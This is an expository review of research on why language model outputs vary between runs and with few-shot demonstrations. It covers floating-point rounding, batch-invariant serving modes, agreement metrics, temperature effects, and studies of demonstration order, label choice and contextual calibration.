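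The output texts changed far more than the scores. On MATH500, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave at least two different outputs across the configurations for over 90% of the problems in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. The extra digits in FP32 make rounding errors so small that they rarely reverse the top two tokens, even though the order of addition can still vary.

Yuan and colleagues report that FP32 takes twice the memory and running time of BF16. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before using it in a multiplication. This used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of outputs diverged. They recommend FP32 for anyone reporting a test score from a single greedy run. Where computing power allows, they prefer several runs with random sampling, reported as an average with error bars.

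### Thread scheduling or batch size

Both groups attribute the different answers to rounding, but they disagree about what changes the order of addition. Yuan and colleagues say it is thread scheduling. A GPU runs many threads in parallel, and if each adds its result to a running total as soon as it finishes, the order depends on tiny differences in timing. Thinking Machines Lab quotes this explanation and argues that it does not apply here, because generating text normally involves no operation in which the order of addition depends on which thread finishes first. When the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on one GPU, the results were identical to the last bit. When it changed the number of rows in the batch, the result for the first row changed.

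Yuan and colleagues compared 12 different configurations in their greedy experiments, so their results cannot isolate the effect of thread timing. That would require repeating the same configuration with the same batches. Du and colleagues repeated runs with the hardware, batch size and number format fixed, and the outputs were identical every time. This is evidence against thread timing as a major cause of differing answers.

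Batch size is therefore the better-supported explanation for answers that vary from hour to hour on the same server, though the measurements by Yuan and colleagues do not depend on their explanation. Changing the type or number of GPUs can also change the order in which numbers are added, so answers can still change when a provider moves a model to different hardware, even with batch-invariant kernels.

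### Other changes a user may not see

Two copies of the same model can give different answers if they use different number formats. Du and colleagues compared BF16 with FP16 on the same GPU and found that 49 to 100% of greedy outputs changed, depending on the model and the task. TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, produced different texts for 59 of 100 grade-school mathematics problems. In 30 of those 59 cases, the top two logits were exactly tied in BF16 at the point where the texts first differed.

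Average accuracy can hide such changes. Qwen2.5-3B answered 27 of 100 problems correctly in BF16 and 28 in FP16, but 19 problems changed between right and wrong: 9 were correct only in BF16 and 10 only in FP16. For Llama-3.2-3B, which was 66% accurate, only 2% changed. More accurate models may change less often, but two models are too few to establish that.

Du and colleagues also tried recomputing the model's final layer in FP32 whenever the top two logits were less than 0.001 apart, which happened at about 1% of tokens. This raised the share of TinyLlama's outputs that were identical in both formats from 41% to 63%, and the model took less than 4% longer to run. The benefit disappeared at batch sizes of eight and above, which limits the method's use on a shared server.

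Prefix caching matters more to people who use few-shot prompts. The owner's prompt begins with the same instruction and demonstrations for every review. A server with prefix caching stores intermediate results for that shared opening and reuses them, which saves time but can alter the rounding. Verma found that turning on the cache changed 34 to 47% of the texts that three models wrote for grade-school math problems. Average accuracy changed by less than one point. Between 1.1 and 2.0% of the answers went from right to wrong, and a similar share went from wrong to right.

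Verma also switched between two attention backends, which implement the same calculation differently. The switch changed 39 to 55% of the texts across three models. Verma reran only one model with the backend unchanged, and under 1% of its texts differed. Updating the server software halfway through a labelling job may therefore introduce more variation than ordinary reruns would.

### Deterministic modes and their cost

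Two widely used open-source programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, now have a mode meant to remove this variation. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists support for NVIDIA GPUs with a compute capability of 8.0 or higher, along with several AMD and Intel processors. An earlier version of the page listed NVIDIA's newer H-series or B-series GPUs as a requirement. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* states that standard servers can give different outputs at temperature zero. The mode is off by default, and SGLang users enable it by starting the server with a special flag.

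SGLang's mode also works at temperatures above zero if the user fixes the seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws. The same prompt and seed then give the same sample, so people who run their own models can get repeatable output without greedy decoding.

The modes do not yet work for every model. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared logits bit for bit while varying the batch, how the server split long prompts, and the use of cached text. It also compared tokens processed as part of a prompt with the same tokens generated one at a time. For Llama3.1-8B, both of vLLM's tested configurations and one of SGLang's two passed every comparison. SGLang's other configuration matched on only 3 of 384 comparisons between prompt processing and generation. For Gemma3-4B, all four configurations had mismatches in every category.

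Logits can differ without changing the output text, so these failures do not show that users would see different answers. They do mean that a user who needs identical text should test the mode on the model they will use. Qin and colleagues built their own engine, Vosti, with a formal proof that covers these variations under stated assumptions. It passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but so far it runs on only one GPU at a time.

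A fixed order of addition prevents a kernel from choosing the fastest way to divide the work, so determinism usually makes inference slower. Estimates of the slowdown also come from LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which announced SGLang's deterministic mode, *LLM-42* (2026), which proposes checking tokens after generation instead, and *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a system with custom deterministic kernels.

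| Source | Method | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Batch-invariant kernels in vLLM | 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 short answers (55 before they improved the attention kernel) |
| LMSYS | SGLang's deterministic mode | Average slowdown of 34% |
| Zhao and colleagues | vLLM's batch-invariant mode | 88.4 milliseconds instead of 19.4 for one generation step with 32 requests |
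| Zhao and colleagues | Padding every batch to a fixed size | 32.6 milliseconds for the same step |
| *LLM-42* | Batch-invariant kernels when 1 of 11 requests needs determinism | 56% fewer tokens per second for the whole batch |
| *EigenAI* | Custom deterministic kernels | About 1.8% more time per request |

These figures come from different models, hardware and workloads, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The *EigenAI* figure is far below the others and was measured by the system's own developers. The slowdown in *LLM-42* affects all 11 requests in the batch, because the server must run them all through the slower kernels when one needs deterministic output. That may help explain why a commercial provider would leave such a mode off.

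Zhao and colleagues' lower-overhead method keeps the standard kernels and fills empty places in each batch with dummy tokens, so that the kernels always divide the work the same way. It also processes each new prompt separately. The method suits labelling thousands of texts at once, but when only one request is active, nearly all the computation is wasted on padding. Identical answers are no longer guaranteed if the hardware, kernel version or number format changes.

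None of these methods makes an answer more likely to be true. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine that returned zero for every logit would be deterministic. Variation also does not imply error. The Feynman texts first diverged between "Queens, New York" and "New York City", and both are correct because Queens is part of New York City. If the shared opening had contained a false birth date, all 1,000 texts would have repeated it, with or without batch-invariant kernels.

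## Experiments that repeat the same prompt

The Feynman experiment counted distinct texts for a single prompt. Someone who labels thousands of items needs to know how many labels would change if the job ran again, which accuracy scores do not measure. Suppose the restaurant owner submits the same five reviews three times with the same prompt.

| Review | Correct label | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
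| 1 | positive | positive | positive | positive |
| 2 | negative | negative | negative | mixed |
| 3 | mixed | mixed | negative | mixed |
| 4 | negative | mixed | negative | mixed |
| 5 | mixed | negative | positive | mixed |
| Accuracy | | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Every run scores 60%, but all three agree only on the first review.

### Measures of agreement

The total agreement rate is the share of items on which all runs agree, here 20%. Atil and colleagues compute it both on the raw text, where one different character counts as a disagreement, and on the answers extracted from it. "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" are different texts with the same answer, so the rate can be 0% on raw text and 100% on answers.

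Total agreement becomes less likely as the number of runs grows. If a model labels a review "negative" 90% of the time and "mixed" 10% of the time, three independent runs all agree 73% of the time, but ten runs all agree only 35% of the time. Agreement rates from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

The share of runs that give the most common answer is a less strict measure than total agreement. For the five reviews, it is 100%, 67%, 67%, 67% and 33%, an average of 67%. An item on which nine of ten runs agree scores higher than one on which only five do, while total agreement counts both as failures.

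Entropy also reflects how the other answers are spread. If $p_k$ is the share of runs that return answer $k$, the entropy of an item in bits is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

The entropy is zero for review 1, 0.92 for each of the next three, and 1.58 for review 5, which is the maximum for three labels. The most common label has a 60% share in both a 60–40 split and a 60–20–20 split, but their entropies are 0.97 and 1.37.

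Runs can also agree by chance. If 90% of reviews are positive, two runs that assigned labels at random in that proportion would agree on 82% of them. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $\bar{P}$ is the share of pairs of runs that agree, and $P_e$ is the share expected from random labels with the same overall frequencies. The owner's three runs form three pairs per review, and 6 of the 15 pairs agree, so $\bar{P}$ is 40%. The runs assigned "positive" 4 times, "negative" 5 times and "mixed" 6 times, which makes $P_e$ 34%. Kappa is therefore 0.09, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

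### Ten runs at temperature zero

Atil and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3 and Mixtral-8x7B on eight multiple-choice tasks. Four tasks came from BIG-Bench Hard, which contains reasoning puzzles, and four from MMLU, which contains exam questions. They ranged from judging whether a path returns to its start to college mathematics, and each had between 100 and 282 questions. The researchers set the temperature to zero, fixed the seed, and ran every model ten times on every task, both with and without demonstrations. This made 80 combinations of model, task and prompt type.

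Accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between runs of the same combination. Agreement depended heavily on the task and the model. With demonstrations, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on 99.6% of logical deduction questions, while Mixtral did so on only 7% of college mathematics questions. Wording varied much more than answers. In a task about humorous edits to film and band names, GPT-4o's answers agreed on 95.2% of questions, but no question produced ten identical texts.

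The study's largest accuracy gaps are easy to misread because they combine results from all ten runs. The "best" accuracy counts a question as right if any run answered it correctly, and the "worst" counts it as wrong if any run answered it incorrectly. The owner's three runs would have a best accuracy of 100% and a worst of 20%, although each scored 60%. For Mixtral on college mathematics, the best was 75% and the worst 3%. Atil and colleagues' discussion presents this 72-point gap as a difference between runs, but the median run scored 31.5%, and no two runs of the same combination differed by more than about 15 points. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, the version Atıl, Aykent and colleagues published in December 2025, still gives a gap of up to 70% in its abstract, but correctly describes it as the gap between the best and worst possible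 performance.

Atil and colleagues ran GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B 20 times each on college mathematics. The scores did not follow a bell curve, so an average with a standard deviation would describe them poorly. They recommend reporting the lowest and highest scores instead. When they ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimizations, the results were identical every time, which fits the idea that batching on shared servers causes much of the variation.

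### What few-shot prompting changed

The few-shot prompts contained three demonstrations for the reasoning puzzles and five for the exam questions, all without written-out reasoning. The table averages Atil and colleagues' results over the eight tasks, weighted equally. Accuracy is the median of ten runs, and the agreement columns give total agreement rates.

| Model | Accuracy, zero-shot | Accuracy, few-shot | Answers agree, zero-shot | Answers agree, few-shot | Texts agree, zero-shot | Texts agree, few-shot |
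|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53% | 67% | 86% | 84% | 77% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 82% | 76% | 81% | 14% | 17% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41% | 59% | 72% | 77% | 30% | 43% |
| Llama-3-70B | 52% | 71% | 64% | 76% | 6% | 23% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 43% | 52% | 66% | 49% | 20% | 16% |
| All five | 53% | 66% | 73% | 73% | 29% | 30% |

Demonstrations raised every model's accuracy, by about 14 points on average, but left average agreement almost unchanged. Answers became more consistent for GPT-4o and both Llama models, slightly less consistent for GPT-3.5, and much less consistent for Mixtral.

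On a task of identifying the shape that a piece of drawing code produces, demonstrations raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 15% to 60% but lowered its answer agreement from 92% to 63%. Without demonstrations, most of its answers were stable but wrong, so the gain in accuracy justified the loss of consistency. Mixtral's agreement on the same task fell from 90% to 12%, while its accuracy stayed at about 27%. One possible reason is that the demonstrations made one wrong answer less probable without making the right answer clearly the most probable, leaving more near-ties that rounding errors could reverse.

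Some of the accuracy gain may come from the format of the answers. On four-option questions about public relations, Llama-3-70B scored 61% with demonstrations but only 26% without them, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. A model of that size could probably answer more of the questions than its zero-shot score suggests, and it may have written answers that the extraction program could not parse. Atil and colleagues acknowledge that this program relies on many hard-coded rules. One pair of figures also looks wrong. For GPT-3.5 on the task about film and band names, zero-shot agreement is higher on raw text (97.2%) than on extracted answers (95.6%), although identical texts should yield identical answers.

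The experiment compared one few-shot setting with one zero-shot setting for each task, so it cannot show whether other demonstrations would have made the answers more stable.

### Longer outputs were less stable

Combinations with longer outputs had lower agreement on both raw text and answers, with and without demonstrations. In the few-shot runs, combinations with higher accuracy also had higher answer agreement. Atil and colleagues suggest that companies could make outputs more stable by limiting the number of generated tokens.

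Longer outputs correlate with less stable answers, but difficult questions may cause both. Near-ties between candidate tokens are a plausible direct cause, since a longer text contains more of them. However, a length limit cuts off the end of a text without changing the earlier tokens, so it can stabilize the answer only if the prompt also makes the model give its label early.

Changing the prompt is a better test of the link between length and instability. Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, requested five programs for each of 829 coding problems. At a temperature of zero, prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning made the programs vary more, and prompts that asked for concise code made them vary less. These results support the link, although the two kinds of prompt differ in more than length.

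Ouyang and colleagues also compared the programs' outputs. At ChatGPT's default temperature of 1, the five programs did not all give the same output on any test for 48% of problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% in the harder CodeContests. A temperature of zero reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

### Average accuracy at higher temperatures

For multiple-choice questions, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 usually changes average accuracy very little. In *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Renze and Guven (2024) gave nine models exam questions on subjects such as law, medicine and mathematics, with one demonstration in each prompt and ten attempts per question. GPT-3.5 answered 1,000 questions at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, and the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant (p = 0.403).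 On a smaller exam, its accuracy fell quickly at temperatures above 1 and reached zero at about 1.6, where the text was incoherent.

The statistical test may have missed small effects. It treats the scores at each temperature as if they came from different questions, but the questions were the same. If the questions had been different and temperature had no effect, about one p-value in twenty would exceed 0.95. On the smaller exam of 100 questions, seven of the nine models had p-values above 0.95, a sign that the test was not sensitive enough. The data are therefore stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

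GPT-3.5 did show significant differences on two of the ten subject exams. At a temperature of zero, the model tended to answer a question correctly in all ten attempts or in none. At higher temperatures, it more often got the same question right in some attempts and wrong in others. Average accuracy stayed similar because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

Tasks that need long answers are more sensitive. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared one greedy run with the average of 32 to 128 sampled runs at a temperature of 1 on the three tests below. MMLU-Redux is a corrected subset of MMLU.

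| Model | MMLU-Redux, greedy | MMLU-Redux, sampled | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, sampled | HumanEval, greedy | HumanEval, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 82.6% | 82.4% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 89.6% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 47.8% | 50.7% | 67.6% | 64.4% | 58.5% | 31.8% |
| Yi-1.5-9B-Chat | 65.5% | 64.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 55.5% | 36.4% |
| Yi-1.5-34B-Chat | 83.2% | 82.2% | 85.4% | 81.7% | 64.6% | 49.3% |

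On multiple-choice questions, scores with sampling and deterministic decoding differ by at most three points, and Llama-3-8B did better with sampling. On coding problems, the same model scored almost 27 points lower with sampling. Song and colleagues attribute the stability of multiple-choice scores to the small number of possible answers. Writing a program takes many more random draws, so there are more chances for one to go wrong. If each draw had a 99.5% chance of being acceptable, a 200-token program would have only a 37% chance of containing no bad draws.

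These averages describe single samples, so they do not contradict the gains that Wang and colleagues obtained by voting over many samples.

Greedy decoding can also produce a correct answer through faulty reasoning. In one GSM8K problem, a boy's ten karate classes cost $60 in total, and the task is to find how many he can miss before each class he attends costs more than $10. Qwen2-7B's greedy output reached the correct answer, 4, but did so by subtracting the price of a class, $6, from the number of classes. Of 128 sampled answers, 89% were wrong. Repeating the greedy run would have suggested that the model could reliably solve the problem.

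### Agreement falls even when accuracy holds

Agreement drops much faster than average accuracy as the temperature rises. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked each question ten times at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. They called a question consistent if at least nine of the ten answers were the same. The table gives their results for six models on MMLU-Redux.

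| Model | Accuracy at 0.3 | Accuracy at 0.7 | Accuracy at 1.0 | Consistent at 0.3 | Consistent at 0.7 | Consistent at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 59.0% | 52.0% | 42.8% | 53% | 25% | 11% |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 64.5% | 63.4% | 61.6% | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| Granite-3.1-8B (base) | 57.5% | 53.5% | 46.2% | 63% | 28% | 11% |
| Granite-3.1-8B-instruct | 64.0% | 62.4% | 59.2% | 78% | 57% | 44% |
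| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 80.5% | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-instruct | 82.6% | 82.5% | 82.3% | 96% | 91% | 87% |

When the temperature rose from 0.3 to 1.0, Llama-3-8B-instruct's accuracy fell by 3 points and its consistency by 29. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, a longer version of the study, that the prompt asked for the letter before any explanation and that most runs stopped after three tokens. These conditions should have favoured stable answers. They did not test a temperature of zero, so the results don't directly show how consistent the model is under greedy decoding.

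Overall accuracy barely changed between runs despite this instability. At a temperature of 1.0, Llama-3-8B-instruct's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points across the ten runs, although its answers to half the questions were inconsistent. On a large test, changes in individual answers mostly cancel out. Even a model with an independent 50% chance of answering each of 3,000 questions correctly in every run would have a standard deviation of just 0.9 points.

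Pinhanez and colleagues chose the threshold of nine out of ten to represent 99% consistency, but questions with lower consistency often pass. If a model gives its most common answer 90% of the time, at least nine of its ten answers will match in about 74% of trials. The percentages in the table may therefore overstate how many questions meet the 99% standard.

Consistent answers were more often correct on this test, particularly at high temperatures. For Llama-3-8B-instruct, accuracy on the consistent questions was 73% at a temperature of 0.3 and 86% at 1.0, probably because only answers with a very high probability are repeated in all ten draws at the higher temperature. The advantage disappeared when a model knew little about the subject. On MedQA, a set of five-option medical questions, Mistral-7B-Instruct was consistent on 79% of questions at 0.3, but only 29% of its consistent answers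 were right.

The two large models in the table were far more consistent than the small ones. Pinhanez and colleagues caution that large models may have memorized more of the test questions from their training data. Song and colleagues found no link between a model's size and how much its scores varied between runs. But the spread of scores is a poor measure of agreement on individual questions, so both findings can be true.

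The base models lost much more accuracy than the instruct models, which are further trained to follow instructions. Grover (2025), in *Reliability Under Randomness*, found a similar pattern while testing whether mixture-of-experts models degrade more at high temperatures than dense models, which use all their weights for every token. The study ran three models on 240 arithmetic problems, once with greedy decoding and four times at each of three temperatures.

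| Model | Type | Greedy | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-7B | Mixture of experts, base | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Mixture of experts, instruct | 30.4% | 30.1% | 30.4% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Dense, instruct | 11.7% | 11.8% | 11.5% | 12.1% |

Only the base model's accuracy declined, and Grover concludes that instruction training matters more than architecture. Grover acknowledges that the experiment alone cannot establish this, because it included no dense base model. Pinhanez and colleagues tested a dense base model, Llama-3-8B, on a different task, and its accuracy fell by 16 points, which supports Grover's conclusion.

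Grover's accuracy figures are less informative about the models' arithmetic because the scoring program compared only the first whole number in each output with the correct answer. It would mark an output wrong if the model repeated the problem before solving it. OLMoE almost always added text to its answers, which may explain part of its very low score.

Grover also defines consistency as the spread of accuracy between runs, so a model that scored 30% every time would count as consistent even if it solved different problems in each run. The paper reports perfect consistency for greedy decoding, but this is based on a single run, which gives no spread to measure.

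### Models without a temperature setting

Users cannot run these comparisons on GPT-5 or other recent models that reject or ignore the temperature setting. They can still choose the instructions, demonstrations and output format, and repeat a request to see whether the answer changes.

Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, asked GPT-5 to write 258 test cases in Alloy, a language for describing the structure of software, and checked each one automatically. The share of valid test cases was 96% with several demonstrations in the prompt, 79% with one and 46% with none, mostly because the model made more syntax errors when it had fewer demonstrations. The few-shot prompt was longer than the zero-shot prompt but cost less to run ($3.56 compared with $4.20), apparently because the model generated fewer reasoning tokens.

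Three runs of the few-shot prompt produced 247, 251 and 246 valid test cases. For 33 of the 43 requirements, all three runs produced the same number of valid cases. This is good evidence that the overall success rate was stable, but Cunha and Macedo note that the test cases themselves may have differed. They ran the zero-shot and one-shot prompts only once each, so their results do not show whether demonstrations made GPT-5 more consistent.

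GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the newest model in these experiments, so the agreement rates are a poor guide to models released in 2026. Users can instead measure agreement on their own items. The test that Pinhanez and colleagues use can take fewer than ten requests per question, because a question passes once it has nine identical answers and fails if the first three answers are all different.

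Such a test would have missed an error that GPT-5 made in all three of Cunha and Macedo's runs. One of their requirements was that a professor cannot teach colleagues, meaning professors who teach a course together. GPT-5 interpreted "colleagues" as any other professor. In each run it wrote three examples that were supposed to break the rule, and all nine were wrong for the same reason.

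## Experiments that change the demonstrations

Repeating a prompt cannot show how much the answer depends on the demonstrations, because every run uses the same ones. Suppose the restaurant owner has 100 labelled reviews and wants to put four of them in the prompt. There are about 3.9 million ways to choose the four and 24 ways to order each set, so there are about 94 million possible prompts, without counting different layouts. All of them show the same task correctly. To find out whether the differences matter, researchers change one feature of the demonstrations at a time and keep the rest of the prompt the same.

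### Which demonstrations, and in what order

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, drew ten random sets of four demonstrations from SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They tested every order of each set on the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. Changing only the order could raise accuracy from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%. Order affected accuracy at least as much as the choice of demonstrations. The model's answer was always the label word with the highest probability, so none of this variation came from random sampling of its output.

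Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, looked for what good orders have in common. They took four sentences, two with each label, and tested all 24 orders on versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 with 0.1 to 175 billion weights. They found no common pattern, and good orders did not carry over between models, so anyone switching models would have to search for a good order again. One order scored 88.7% on the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% on the next largest. The rankings of the 24 orders on the 2.7-billion-weight and 175-billion-weight versions of GPT-3 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05.

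Larger models were less sensitive to the order of the demonstrations, but only on some tasks. On SST-2, the standard deviation of accuracy was 10.7 points for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 and 0.6 points for the largest. On a task that involved classifying sentences as subjective or objective, the largest model's standard deviation was still 7.3 points.

With most of the bad orders, the model gave nearly every item the same label. Lu and colleagues used this pattern to pick an order without any further labelled data. The model generates artificial reviews and labels them under each order, and the researchers compute the entropy of the labels. An order that produces 95 "positive" labels out of 100 has an entropy of 0.29 bits, while one that produces 55 has an entropy of 0.99 bits, so the method prefers the second. For the largest GPT-2 on SST-2, the selected orders averaged 81.8% accuracy,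 compared with 66.8% for all orders. Because the method favours an even spread of labels, it suits a balanced dataset like SST-2 better than it would suit one with mostly positive reviews.

*Order Matters* (2025) separated the effect of the demonstrations' order from the effect of which demonstrations were chosen. Like earlier work, it found that order matters and that universally good orders are hard to identify.

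Average accuracy can understate how much the choice of demonstrations matters. In *Don't Take Things Out of Context*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct the 1,319 GSM8K problems 45 times, each time with a different demonstration that included step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy averaged 67.7%, and the best and worst demonstrations were only 4 points apart. But the model got just 146 problems right every time and 52 wrong every time, and its success on the other 85% depended on the demonstration.

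Even if the model solves a problem 98% of the time, it has only a 40% chance of solving it in all 45 attempts. The comparison also has only one run per demonstration, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

Some errors, however, clearly came from the demonstration. In one case the model copied a number from the demonstration (160 quarters in a jar) into its solution to a different problem. Yan and colleagues examined 180 wrong answers to problems that the model usually solved, and 17 contained information copied this way. From the model's attention patterns, which indicate how strongly each token influences others, they estimate that demonstrations distracted it in about 60% of the 180 cases. When they blocked the influence of the suspect tokens, accuracy on AQuA, a set of algebra questions, rose from 40.9% to 46.9%. The gain for Llama-3-70B was only 0.4 points.

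### Three biases and a correction

Zhao and colleagues traced much of GPT-3's instability to three biases. Majority-label bias is a preference for answers that appear often in the prompt. On a factual-recall test with four demonstrations, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one from the demonstrations, although only 24.7% should have. Recency bias is a preference for answers near the end of the prompt. With three positive demonstrations followed by one negative, the model labelled nearly 90% of sentences negative. Common-token bias is a preference for words that were frequent in training. On a topic-labelling task with equal numbers of each topic, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

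Their remedy, contextual calibration, measures the bias with an input that has no content. The user keeps the demonstrations and submits "N/A" in place of a review. An unbiased model would give each label the same probability, but with two film-review demonstrations, one of each label, GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8%. The method then transforms the probabilities $\hat{p}$ of a real item:

$$\hat{q} = \text{softmax}(W\hat{p} + b), \qquad W = \text{diag}(\hat{p}_{\text{cf}})^{-1}, \quad b = 0$$

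Here $\hat{p}_{\text{cf}}$ contains the label probabilities for the content-free input. Since the softmax preserves order, this amounts to dividing each label's probability by its probability when the input is "N/A" and choosing the label with the largest result. The table applies this to the restaurant owner's review about the long wait, with invented probabilities for "N/A".

| Label | Probability for "N/A" | Probability for the review | Ratio |
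|---|---|---|---|
| negative | 50% | 45% | 0.90 |
| mixed | 30% | 40% | 1.33 |
| positive | 20% | 15% | 0.75 |

The corrected answer, "mixed", is right. The model already favoured "negative" without the review, and adding the review made "negative" slightly less likely. The correction subtracts a different amount from each label's logit, so unlike a change of temperature, it can alter which label ranks first.

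Contextual calibration raised the average accuracy of GPT-2 and GPT-3 by up to 30 points and made them less sensitive to the choice of prompt. When Lu and colleagues applied it to every order of their two-demonstration prompts, accuracy rose a great deal but still varied widely with the order. The method also needs the label probabilities, which a service that returns only text does not provide. Despite its name, it does not calibrate a model in the statistical sense.

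### Wrong labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested how much correct labels matter by replacing the labels in 16-demonstration prompts with random ones. They used six language models, up to the largest version of GPT-3, on as many as 26 datasets. Scores fell by 0 to 5 points, with average losses of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. In most cases, the models still did better than with no demonstrations.

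In a task with two labels, about half of the random labels are correct by chance. Min and colleagues therefore also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, lost nearly 10% on classification but still beat its zero-shot score.

Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the demonstration texts with sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points for most of the tested models. Replacing the label words with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. The models seem to have used the demonstrations mainly to identify the permitted labels, the kind of text to expect and the layout, and to have relied on their training to match texts to labels.

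That works for sentiment, which appears many times in any large model's training data. The restaurant owner's rule that one compliment plus one complaint counts as "mixed" is more arbitrary, and if the instruction does not state it, the model could learn it only from the labels. The experiments did not test such rules separately.

Wei and colleagues replied in 2023 with *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, in which they also changed the labels. According to Qiu and colleagues' summary, the result was that larger models can infer a new labelling rule from the prompt. Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) similarly write in *The Few-shot Dilemma* that larger models can follow labels that contradict what they learned in training, while small models cannot. Wrong labels may therefore do more harm in a more capable model. The newer experiments by Tang and Qiu kept all labels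 correct, so they do not show how much random labels would harm a model from 2025 or 2026.

### Correct labels on altered texts

Qiu and colleagues, who proposed the idea of contextual evidence shift, measured how much harm correct demonstrations can do. They put 32 film-review demonstrations in the prompt and replaced a growing share with altered but still correct versions, such as "I can't say this film is wonderful", labelled negative. Every model used greedy decoding and had to answer with one of the two labels. They averaged accuracy over 100 random selections of demonstrations.

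The last column of the table shows a control in which neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east" replaced all 32 texts.

| Model | Zero-shot | None altered | 50% altered | 75% altered | All altered | All neutral facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4% | 100.0% | 95.0% | 80.3% | 56.9% | 85.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 98.9% | 96.6% | 90.9% | 66.0% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90.0% | 96.8% | 96.9% | 95.7% | 92.1% | 94.9% |
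| Gemma-4 2B | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.1% | 95.9% | 83.2% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 97.0% | 92.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

With all demonstrations altered, Llama-3.1-8B scored 32 points below its zero-shot result. (The paper's discussion gives 96.4% and 98.2% as the two Llama models' scores with unaltered demonstrations, but the full results list these figures as zero-shot scores.) Neutral facts lowered scores much less, so the altered texts did more than distract the models from the task. A prompt full of reversed phrases apparently led the smaller models to treat reversal as part of the rule.

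The effect still appears in small models from 2026 but is very weak in the largest ones. It also requires an extreme prompt. Every model in the table still scored at least 95% when half of the demonstrations were altered. The test is easy and, judging by the zero-shot percentages, seems to contain only about 110 sentences, so differences of a percentage point or two mean little.

On harder tasks, less alteration was enough to lower scores. In a test on logic puzzles with eight demonstrations, the researchers added irrelevant facts to the demonstrations and shuffled their premises without changing the answers. On the hardest puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B scored 53.0% with no demonstrations, 57.8% with ordinary ones and 51.9% when all eight were altered. Even unaltered demonstrations did not help two of the 2026 models. With them, Gemma-4 31B fell from 87.3% to 85.9% and Qwen3.5-9B from 73.3% to 71.5%.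 Qwen3.5-27B gained 5 points from the same prompts, so these small losses do not apply to new models in general.

Qiu and colleagues also varied the position of the altered film reviews, in effect retesting recency bias. With 24 of the 32 altered, Llama-2-7B scored 77.6% when they were at the end of the prompt and 81.1% when they were at the start, which is consistent with the earlier finding. But Llama-3.1-8B scored 97.1% with the altered reviews at the end and only 83.4% with them at the start, and Qwen2.5-3B also scored lower with them at the start. Position still matters in these models, but the last demonstrations are not always the most influential. The experiments did not retest majority-label or common-token bias.

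### The number of demonstrations

Adding demonstrations can raise accuracy, lower it or barely change it. When Zhao and colleagues went from no demonstrations to one on the topic-labelling task, GPT-3's average accuracy fell from 36.0% to 25.9%. Such drops occurred because the model tended to repeat the label of the only example in the prompt. Min and colleagues found that scores hardly rose beyond eight demonstrations. Lu and colleagues found that using more demonstrations raised GPT-2's accuracy but left the model just as sensitive to the order of the demonstrations.

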